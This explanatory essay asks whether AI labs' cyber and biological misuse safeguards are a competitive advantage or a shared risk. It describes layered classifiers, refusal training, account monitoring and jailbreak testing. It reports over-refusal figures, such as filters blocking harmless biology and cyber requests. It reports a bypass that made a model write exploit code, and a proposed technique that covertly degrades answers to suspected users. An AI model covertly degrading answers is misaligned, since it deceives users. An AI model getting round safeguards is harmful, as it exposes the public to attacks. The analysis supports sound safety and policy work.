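# Cyber and biological safeguards at AI labs as competitive advantage or shared risk management

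## What the safeguards are and what keeping them private can mean

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, sell those models to the public and try to stop the very small share of people who would misuse them. They guard most heavily against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A safeguard is any measure that helps prevent misuse, from training a model to refuse harmful requests to using programs and staff to monitor customers' behavior. Each lab decides how much to tell outsiders about how its safeguards work.

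People describe a lab's decision to share a safeguard or keep it private in two ways. In the first, the safeguard is a competitive advantage that wins the lab business and that rivals cannot quickly copy, so the lab has an ordinary commercial reason to keep it private. In the second, it is a way of managing a shared risk. A successful attack would harm the public and the whole industry, whichever lab's model the attacker used, so there is a case for sharing what works. A safeguard is made up of quite different parts, though both descriptions tend to treat it as a single object that a lab either hides or reveals.

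### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose that someone with an ordinary account asks a model for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. The sender could be a graduate student or someone who wants to grow the virus as a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company published with the model, describes in some detail what happens next.

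The first safeguard a message reaches is the model's own training. Labs teach refusal by fine-tuning a model on examples of dangerous requests paired with the responses they want, and by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They also attack the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick it past its refusals, and train it on the ones that work. On a scale from 0 to 1, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe biology requests and 0.970 on dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad purposes. It refused 98.2% of jailbreak prompts on severe biology topics, compared with 10.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its older models, though half of them came from an attacker that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data.

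Refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, as *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) points out. A new jailbreak, or a little further training on harmful material, can bring that knowledge out again. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety.

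So labs add classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. OpenAI runs two kinds on Astra. One kind, used in higher-risk settings, monitors the numerical activity inside the model as it writes an answer. If the pattern suggests that something harmful is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until another check blocks the answer or lets it resume. The other kind covers every conversation. A fast filter picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model compares them with a written taxonomy of threats. This layer would probably stop the virus request, because OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help the layer withholds, in addition to what the model has learned to refuse.

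The safeguards also block the student's legitimate request. This is called over-refusal, and labs balance it against missed attacks. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, measured both on Astra with safeguards running. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

An attacker can split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, or spread the pieces over several accounts, and a filter that checks one message at a time will miss this. Labs therefore also watch accounts over weeks. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may have software or a person review it, and may then monitor it more closely, switch it to a stricter version of the model, cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber features, or ban it. The company worries less about a single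 answer that slips past one layer because it assumes a would-be weapon maker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps. The case for accepting an imperfect filter depends heavily on that assumption.

Identity checks can restore access for the student, or at least for the student's institute. Under restricted access, a lab gives a dangerous capability only to users it has vetted. At OpenAI, a life-sciences organisation that passes the checks can get some dual-use help that ordinary accounts cannot, but OpenAI still monitors its use and blocks the highest-risk categories.

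All of these controls run on the lab's own computers, so the last layer protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Stein-Perlman (2025) explains in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a lab controls the safeguards when people use a model through its service, but anyone who holds the weights can easily switch them off. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra, limits who can reach them and restricts outgoing network traffic.

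No layer here is reliable alone, and stacking them helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in twenty and the misses are unrelated, about one in 8,000 gets past all three, but if the same trick causes all the misses, one in twenty still gets through. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

### The parts, and who gets to see them

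Several things in this account could be secret while the rest is public.

| Part | What it is | For the virus request |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The design of the layers and the links between them | A fast topic filter that hands messages to a slower reviewing model |
| Written policy | The rules that sort requests into allowed and forbidden | The line between general virology and help with a failing experiment |
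| Training data | The examples that teach the model and the classifiers that line | Sample requests about dangerous agents, each with the right response |
| Classifier weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained classifier | A working copy of the filter, which its holder could probe offline |
| Alarm thresholds | The scores at which the system blocks an answer or opens a review | How many such questions one account can send before someone looks |
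| Test results | Measured rates of catches, misses and over-refusals | SecureBio's 82.9% and 95.3% |
| Records of failures | Jailbreaks that worked, and the repairs | The wording that got an answer out |
| Intelligence about attackers | What the lab knows of hostile users and their habits | The other accounts that the same person opened |

Some parts of a safeguard system are more useful than others to whoever receives them. Patterns of internal activity vary between models, so OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each one. Another lab would gain little from the classifier weights, I would guess almost nothing, but it could use the method. The written policy is more sensitive than it looks. OpenAI found that its internal testers could discover jailbreaks more easily when they had the safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning than when they had only the model's replies.

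Four audiences matter for any of these parts: the lab alone, auditors and governments, other labs, and the public. Calling a part "private" is clear only if one specifies who can see it. A lab that shows its alarm thresholds only to a government tester has kept them private from other labs and the public, but not from the government. In closed-group sharing, a lab gives information to named firms, auditors or governments under confidentiality and does not publish it. Attackers are not listed separately because they can read whatever the public can.

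A single release can use all four settings. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards and kept a fuller internal report for the people who decided on the launch. It showed its detailed biological threat scenarios to selected third parties but withheld them from the public as an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it reached people able to misuse it. Four outside testing firms got a special interface that showed which layer had stopped each attempt. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

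A lab can't keep a running safeguard completely secret from users, because every blocked answer reveals something about what it blocks. The Frontier Model Forum lists a proposed technique called tar pitting that tries to avoid this. The system quietly slows or degrades its answers to a user it suspects, instead of refusing. This works only until the user notices, and it could badly mislead an honest researcher whom the system has misjudged.

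### Why safety claims now rest on safeguards

A lab can defend releasing a model by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities, or by conceding that it may have them and showing that safeguards prevent their misuse. Labs relied on the first argument until the spring of 2025. According to Stein-Perlman, four of them then switched to the second: Anthropic in May with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. Each said that its best model might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons, but that filters and security made the release acceptable. Stein-Perlman thought the published evidence for the filters was decent at Anthropic and OpenAI, though short of a full safety case, and scant or dubious at the other two. He was more critical of security, where the companies either did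 not claim that they could keep hacker groups from stealing the model weights or made claims that he doubted.

The same happened in cybersecurity in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later.

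OpenAI's rulebook for such cases, the *Preparedness Framework*, forbids deploying a model at the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. So Astra is on sale because OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough, based on a report that the public has not seen.

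This changes how secrecy affects outside scrutiny. When a lab claimed that its model was too weak to be dangerous, any expert with an account could judge the claim by asking the model hard questions. A claim that safeguards will hold is harder to check from outside, because someone who fails to break them in a week has learned little about whether an attacker could break them in six months.

Stein-Perlman considered misuse through a lab's own service a fairly small problem compared with stolen weights and models that pursue their own goals. He argued that labs largely know how to prevent such misuse and, in the worst case, can stop offering the model widely. The testing of Astra partly supports his view. None of the four outside firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the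 company had to add protections.

### The test with the safeguards off

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The report made it clearer how much the safeguards have to hold back. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, that AISI had built. In April, a model had for the first time completed an easier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in.

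The network belongs to a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. Each model started on an attacker's computer with network access but no login. Its only guidance was the objective of recovering the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator.

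GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and lost a twelfth to an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The institute regards the results as a minimum.

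Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. No security team was watching or responding. The testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could "perhaps likely" break into some British company networks unaided.

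AISI ran all of this with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the test measured the models' underlying ability and gives no evidence of how well the safeguards would have stopped a customer who tried the same thing. It does show what a safeguard failure could release, and for how little money. Any one lab's safeguards can also restrict these abilities only for a limited time. Haigh expects models with freely downloadable weights to have comparable abilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they trail the best models by four to six months, and users can strip the safeguards out of these downloadable models.

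### Two questions

Whether labs should keep their safeguards private depends partly on who benefits from them. If a safeguard mostly wins customers, the lab itself gets the benefit. If it mostly prevents harm to strangers, much of its value is an externality, a benefit that goes to others, and a lab left to itself will probably do too little of this work and share too little of what it learns. The answer may differ between parts of a lab's safeguards. A classifier that disrupts fewer biologists' work helps the lab sell subscriptions, while a record of a new jailbreak is useful to any lab whose model has the same vulnerability.

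Knowing what kind of good a safeguard is does not settle how secret it should be. A lab can show a trade secret to a government auditor without handing it to a rival. A shared risk can be a strong reason to tell other labs about a weakness and an equally strong reason to keep it from the public, which includes attackers. So for each part of a safeguard, one has to ask whom the lab is keeping it from and whether the reason given applies to that audience.

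## The case that safeguards are a competitive advantage

The management scholar Jay Barney set out the usual tests of a competitive advantage in a 1991 paper, "Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage". A resource gives a firm a lasting advantage if it is valuable, few competitors have it, they would struggle to imitate it, and they have no substitute for it. A resource is valuable if it raises the firm's income or lowers its costs.

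A classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks or biological weapons might pass these tests. It is valuable to the lab only if someone rewards the lab for having it. Several labs have some kind of filter, so only a good one could be rare. Rivals may be able to copy the design easily but have trouble reproducing the training examples. A lab with a bad biology classifier can also block nearly every biology question as a crude substitute, which stops attackers about as well but annoys far more people.

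The commercial argument for secrecy assumes that buyers or regulators will reward the lab with the better safeguards, and that rivals can't match those safeguards soon without help. If both assumptions are true, a lab that publishes its work gives competitors part of that reward. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the resulting secrecy "safety hoarding". Its writer is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and thinks that mundane reasons, such as a lack of time to write papers, may explain most of it.

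### Who would pay for a better safeguard

The essay argues that corporate buyers care about safety and reliability, so a lab known as the only safe one would lose an advantage by publishing its methods. But "safety" covers different things here. A bank wants a model that keeps its data private and doesn't invent figures, because the bank suffers if the model fails. Stopping a stranger from growing a virus protects the bank equally whether it buys from that lab or a rival.

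If one lab's safeguards cut the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, every company benefits from that reduction, whether or not it is a customer. A purchasing manager who chooses a different lab gives up almost none of the benefit, so has almost no reason to pay extra for the safeguards. This externality problem is the most serious objection to the first premise.

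A reputation could still carry over from one kind of safety to the other. A buyer who can't inspect how a lab handles data might treat its visible care about weapons as a sign that it is careful in general. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about buyers. Dubach (2026) doubts that the effect is large in *Two Anthropics*, an essay on his personal blog about the company's value to investors. He describes Anthropic's contracts in regulated industries as the result of head-to-head trials between vendors, and concludes that safety limits constrain the company more than they protect it from competition. He also gives an example in which a reputation for limits lost the company a customer. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A judge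 temporarily blocked the government's action in March 2026. Limits on what a customer can do differ from safeguards against attackers, but buyers may not draw the distinction.

A lab that already has tested safeguards could also benefit if a government starts to require them, because it could keep selling while others catch up. Such a requirement was a realistic prospect by mid-2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had sent labs a draft of voluntary safety standards, and that Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill to set up testing of frontier models before deployment. The head start would probably be short, since other labs would know from a clear rule what to build.

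Better safeguards also bring more ordinary commercial benefits. A classifier with fewer over-refusals helps a lab keep legitimate customers, such as a graduate student troubleshooting a virus experiment, and one that needs less computing power lets the lab earn a higher margin or charge less. The lab collects these benefits itself, so its incentive doesn't depend on concern for other people. They also make it possible to measure whether a safeguard helps or burdens the business.

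### What the safeguards cost

Classifiers take computing power to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The extra refusals seem tolerable, but the added cost is a real handicap against a competitor that runs no classifier.

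A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that removed most of that overhead. It starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation: in an example using two of Google's open models, it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per fragment of text, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. In real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Because the probe never refuses a request by itself, the lab can set its threshold low.

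The whole arrangement used 3.5% of the computing power that the previous generation of classifiers needed. If that earlier generation still used roughly as much as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model. Paid testers found one serious hole in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. One hole is a small number from which to estimate a rate, but there is no sign that using less computing power weakened the defence.

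By Anthropic's figures, the computing power that safeguards use is mostly no longer a handicap, but the same isn't true of over-refusal. The 2026 system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic released the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with far broader filters, and requests that triggered them went to a weaker model. AiNews' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust based AI access* gives the company's estimate of how often that happened. Anthropic later reported that it happened less often, for biology in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and for cybersecurity in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version.

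| System | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, January 2025 | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations | 0.38% |
| Improved classifiers, January 2026 | Requests flagged in a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Sessions that set off the filters | Under 5% |
| Fable 5 after an update, August 2026 | Change in biology requests sent to a weaker model | About 85% fewer |
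| Fable 5.1, later in 2026 | Change in harmless cyber requests blocked | 60% fewer |

These rows don't form a single trend. A session contains many requests, so "under 5%" and "0.05%" are not directly comparable, and the Fable filters also cover cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. Part of the last improvement comes from Anthropic's policy decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Still, labs clearly tend to block more when they launch a stronger model, because it has more abilities that could do harm. The rise in over-refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern.

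Monitoring also annoys customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' traffic so that it could look for misuse. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers pushed back. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's share prospectus closely, lists the issue among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, along with lukewarm reactions to some of its models and an impressive rival, Astra. Anthropic responded with a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Corporate buyers will pay, out of self-interest, for a service that can watch for attackers without the lab holding their data. This is probably the best example of a misuse safeguard becoming a selling point, and it appeals to buyers because it is less of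 a nuisance than the original policy.

### Permission to sell, and the June 2026 withdrawal

A lab that cannot release its best model earns nothing from it, so the biggest commercial reward for a safeguard may be permission to sell at all. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model as strong as Fable 5, and limited such a model to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, on June 9, it put Fable 5 on general sale. Because Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, Anthropic let only a small group of trusted partners use it, for cyberdefence.

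Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both off for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

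Anthropic's explanation is that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic says the bypass only allowed routine defensive work that the filters had been blocking out of caution.

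Officials' remarks fit the first part of this account. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would then return to general release. But the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, never publicly explained them, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) places them in the context of the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. A reported hole in a safeguard most likely prompted the order, but nobody outside the government can say how much the quarrel contributed.

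There is better evidence that safeguards helped bring the models back. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Lau and colleagues report that the centre's director also took part in the talks about restoring access. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

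However, the classifier was only part of the agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. No public evidence separates the classifier's effect from that of these commitments.

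This episode supports the first premise, with complications. Losing its best model for nineteen days is a heavy penalty for a lab, so regulators can clearly reward and punish. But the government shut off Anthropic's models even though the company believed its original safeguards already worked. The decision depended on what officials believed about the safeguards, which gives a lab a reason to show them how its safeguards work. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the change that helped return Fable to the market made it a slightly worse product. The shutdown also did not give Anthropic's main rival an open market. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, after its own discussions with the government, released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

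Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude filter that blocked almost all biology queries, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the following weeks it rewrote the rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. Any lab could have launched with such a broad filter. The more precise classifier was useful afterwards, for winning back people with everyday health questions. Even after the August update, Fable 5 sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists still could not use it for much of their research.

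### How hard a safeguard is to copy

The second premise looks weak for methods, given what has been published. Anthropic's paper describes its two-stage design down to the weights in the final average, so a competent rival could build something similar. Rivals may not need the paper, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI already had a two-stage filter, and Astra's safeguards include classifiers that, like the probe, use the model's internal activity. Whether OpenAI borrowed the idea or reached it independently, the general method isn't rare.

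Training data and working experience are probably harder to reproduce. The best evidence on how companies view such material comes from another industry. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied why makers of self-driving cars seldom share records of crashes and near-crashes, although sharing them could make all their cars safer. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with large-scale driving data, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Most worked at carmakers or specialist firms, and one was a university professor. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes.

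The interviewees all saw benefits in sharing. One pointed out how wasteful it was for many companies to drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. They thought privacy, the usual objection, was manageable because their firms already blurred faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that it may serve as an excuse. Companies held back because the data revealed how they worked. A collection of crash records could show how a company defines a dangerous event, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its cars still fail and who might be legally liable. Finding the rare important moments in ordinary driving data took expensive labour, and one interviewee described an in-house labelling department of 600 to 700 people. After doing that work, staff regarded the result as company property, even though they agreed that road safety was a public good. "The data is the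 new gold," one said, because the first firm to find a solution is the first to reach the market.

Another interviewee said that everybody thinks they have "a unique competitive advantage." Firms can't all have the same advantage, though several interviewees acknowledged that different firms may lead in different parts of the work. The study records what staff believe about their data and does not measure whether keeping it secret ever led to a sale. Its sample is small and Western, and recruiting through personal contacts may have favoured people who are unusually willing to talk.

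AI labs' safeguard data resembles car companies' crash data in what it reveals and the work it takes to produce. A file of successful jailbreaks reveals a firm's weak points, and a labelled set of dangerous requests reflects months of expert judgement. The benefit to customers differs, however. Crash data helps make cars safer for the people who buy them, while a classifier against bioweapons mostly protects people other than the lab's customers. The commercial reasons for keeping crash data private are therefore stronger than those for keeping a bioweapons filter private. *On closed-door AI safety research* also mentions that car companies, unlike language-model companies, had to show that their products were safe before deploying them. That contrast has been less sharp since June 2026.

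### Publishing as a way to compete

The argument for secrecy also depends on a lab losing its reward when rivals learn the method. If the reward is a reputation, the lab may earn it by publishing. If Anthropic had kept its work secret, outsiders such as customers and officials would not have known about the 40-fold saving in computing power and would have had little reason to trust the filters.

This is close to the idea that Anthropic calls a "race to the top". As Dubach explains it, a lab that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise less careful labs will set the standards there. Being at the frontier lets it hire strong researchers and makes others take its published practices seriously. Rivals see that the practices work and copy them, and the whole industry changes how it works. On this view, the first lab wants its practices to be copied, and its reward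 is to be known as the lab that others follow.

The strategy is coherent but hard to confirm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have written safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, as the theory predicts, but Dubach observes that the same regulatory pressure on all three labs could have produced this result without any of them leading. He proposes comparing how quickly new capabilities and safety practices spread between labs, and thinks the evidence up to May 2026 showed capabilities spreading faster. He also sees a weakness in the incentives, because competitors will be less willing to be seen imitating Anthropic as it becomes a more serious commercial rival.

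The race to the top and the hoarding argument therefore support opposite policies for the same classifier. Which policy is right depends on whether customers reward the lab that invented a safeguard or any lab that has one. In the second case, publishing gives the advantage away. Anthropic seems to mix the two policies. In conversations quoted in the LessWrong essay, two Anthropic researchers said that staff are largely free to publish, that the company weighs the benefits of publishing against the downsides, and that it previously had a policy of publishing safety research even at some commercial loss.

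### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's draft prospectus, quoted by Wang and Soni of Reuters in September 2026, states the company's belief that building trustworthy AI is "a collective responsibility and that the market will reward it." The version made public in October warns that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Such an incident could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation, and could hurt Anthropic's business even if its own models were not at fault.

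Both statements deserve some skepticism, since the first is a sales pitch and the second comes from a list of risk factors, which lawyers write to be exhaustive. The filing also qualifies the pitch, because it says the returns on safety investment are unclear and does not disclose how much the company spends. Zvi thinks the document plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that the company won't slow its model development alone and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

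The two statements can both be true. Customers might prefer the lab with the better record in ordinary times and turn against all labs after a disaster. But the statements have different implications when a lab discovers a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model. The competitor's weakness is an opportunity if the market rewards a lab for being safer than its rivals, but if one incident can damage every lab, that weakness threatens the lab's own revenue in a way it can't prevent by improving its own classifier.

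## The case that safeguards manage a shared risk

A successful attack would do more harm to the public than to rival labs, whose losses Anthropic's prospectus warns about. Most people who caught an engineered virus or lost power in an attack on the grid would not be customers of the lab whose model helped the attacker.

Risk management means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then making it rarer or milder. A company has good reason to do this when it pays for the accidents itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new classifier would cost a lab $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by one in 10,000. The expected saving to the world is $100 million a year, far more than the classifier costs. But if the lab's own loss in such an outbreak would be $10 billion, its expected saving is only $1 million a year, and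 it would lose $19 million a year by running the classifier. The rest of the saving is an externality, because it goes to people outside the lab. The threat of another forced withdrawal like the one in June 2026 raises the lab's share of the loss, but a company can't lose more than it is worth.

Economists call something a public good if everyone can enjoy it whether or not they paid, and if one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. A low risk of AI-assisted epidemics fits that description. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect markets to supply too little of it, because each company pays the full cost of its own precautions and can hope to rely on everyone else's. They also distinguish the good from the tools that produce it. A lab can easily keep its classifier from rivals, even though it can't exclude anyone from the safety the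 classifier creates.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a global good could blur the responsibility of the few companies that build the most capable models. They add that companies may do less safety work if they expect to give it away, and that some safety research also makes models more capable, so sharing it could spread the danger. That last concern has little force here, because they count testing protocols and tools that detect harmful content among the work that is easy to separate from capability.

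### Weakest links and best shots

How badly a group neglects a public good depends on how the members' efforts combine. The usual assumption was that they add up, but the economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases. Everyone gets the level of protection that the least careful member provides if the good is weakest-link, or the level that the most successful member reaches if it is best-shot. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with city walls. A single wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch, but if a city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

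Protection against misuse is partly a best-shot problem and partly a weakest-link problem. Inventing a safeguard is close to a best shot. Once Anthropic found a way to run its classifiers with a small fraction of the computing power, any lab that could learn the method no longer had to invent it. Deploying safeguards is closer to a weakest link, because an attacker who needs help from only one model can get it unless every suitable model refuses. Sharing matters because it can bring the best lab's invention to the lab with the weakest protection.

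Hirshleifer's result is fairly encouraging for weakest-link goods. Group members neglect them much less than ordinary public goods, because anyone who slacks lowers the outcome for the whole group, including themselves. Members neglect best-shot goods more than ordinary ones, because each can wait for somebody else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people playing contribution games and found strong support.

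Varian's version shows why the hope may not extend to AI labs. Let x be the lowest effort in the group and P(x) the chance that nothing goes wrong, which rises with x but by less and less. Each lab gains v if nothing goes wrong and pays c per unit of effort. A lab acting alone adds effort until one more unit is worth just what it costs, so v × P′(x) = c, where P′(x) is the extra safety from that unit. A group of n identical labs acting together would stop where n × v × P′(x) = n × c. The n cancels, so the labs do what is best for the group without coordinating.

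But this counts only the labs' own losses. If we extend Varian's model to include W, the value of safety to everyone else, the best stopping point is where (n × v + W) × P′(x) = n × c. If the public would bear nine-tenths of the loss, W is nine times n × v. The labs should then continue until another unit of effort adds only a tenth as much safety as it did at the point where they would stop by themselves.

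Labs also differ from one another. When the members of a group differ, Varian finds that the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security for all, and nobody has a reason to do more than that member. Real labs do more, which suggests that the model leaves something out. A likely candidate is the "weakest target" game, which *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds to the older list of games. In that game the attacker strikes the least protected member and the others escape. A lab that doesn't want its model to be the one that helped the attacker therefore has a reason to stay better protected than its rivals, even if the attacker just uses another lab's model and the public is no safer.

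### Three labs and one attacker

This example uses three labs, again with invented figures. Lab A's safeguards let through 2% of determined attempts at misuse, lab B's let through 10% and lab C's let through 40%. The table compares what happens if A halves its own rate to 1% with what happens if A shares what it knows and C's rate falls to 10%.

| | Attacker goes to the weakest lab | Attempts spread evenly | Attacker tries all three labs |
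|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 17.3% | 47.1% |
| A improves to 1% | 40% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| C improves to 10% | 10% | 7.3% | 20.6% |

If the attacker knows which lab is weakest, A's work on its own safeguards doesn't change the success rate, while sharing cuts it by three-quarters. If attackers pick a lab at random, A's improvement lowers the success rate by a third of a percentage point, compared with ten points from C's. The last column assumes that the attacker makes one determined attempt at each lab and that the attempts succeed or fail independently. In that case too, sharing lowers the success rate far more than A's improvement does.

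Real models differ at least as much as the invented ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 398 dangerous biology questions to 52 models, ten times each. Specialists with PhDs wrote the questions, and models should have refused to answer any of them for an ordinary user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. A user would have gained little by trying several models, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 questions, and consulting six models raised the total only to 388.

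These figures measure willingness to answer. Marshall and colleagues did not grade whether the answers were correct or would help anyone in a laboratory, and they used no jailbreaks. Those are large gaps, because an old model that readily gives a wrong protocol is of little use to an attacker. About 60% of the questions were answered by at least one of four recent closed models, which only their developers can run, and that share would be the same without Claude Opus 4.8.

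### Where the example is too simple

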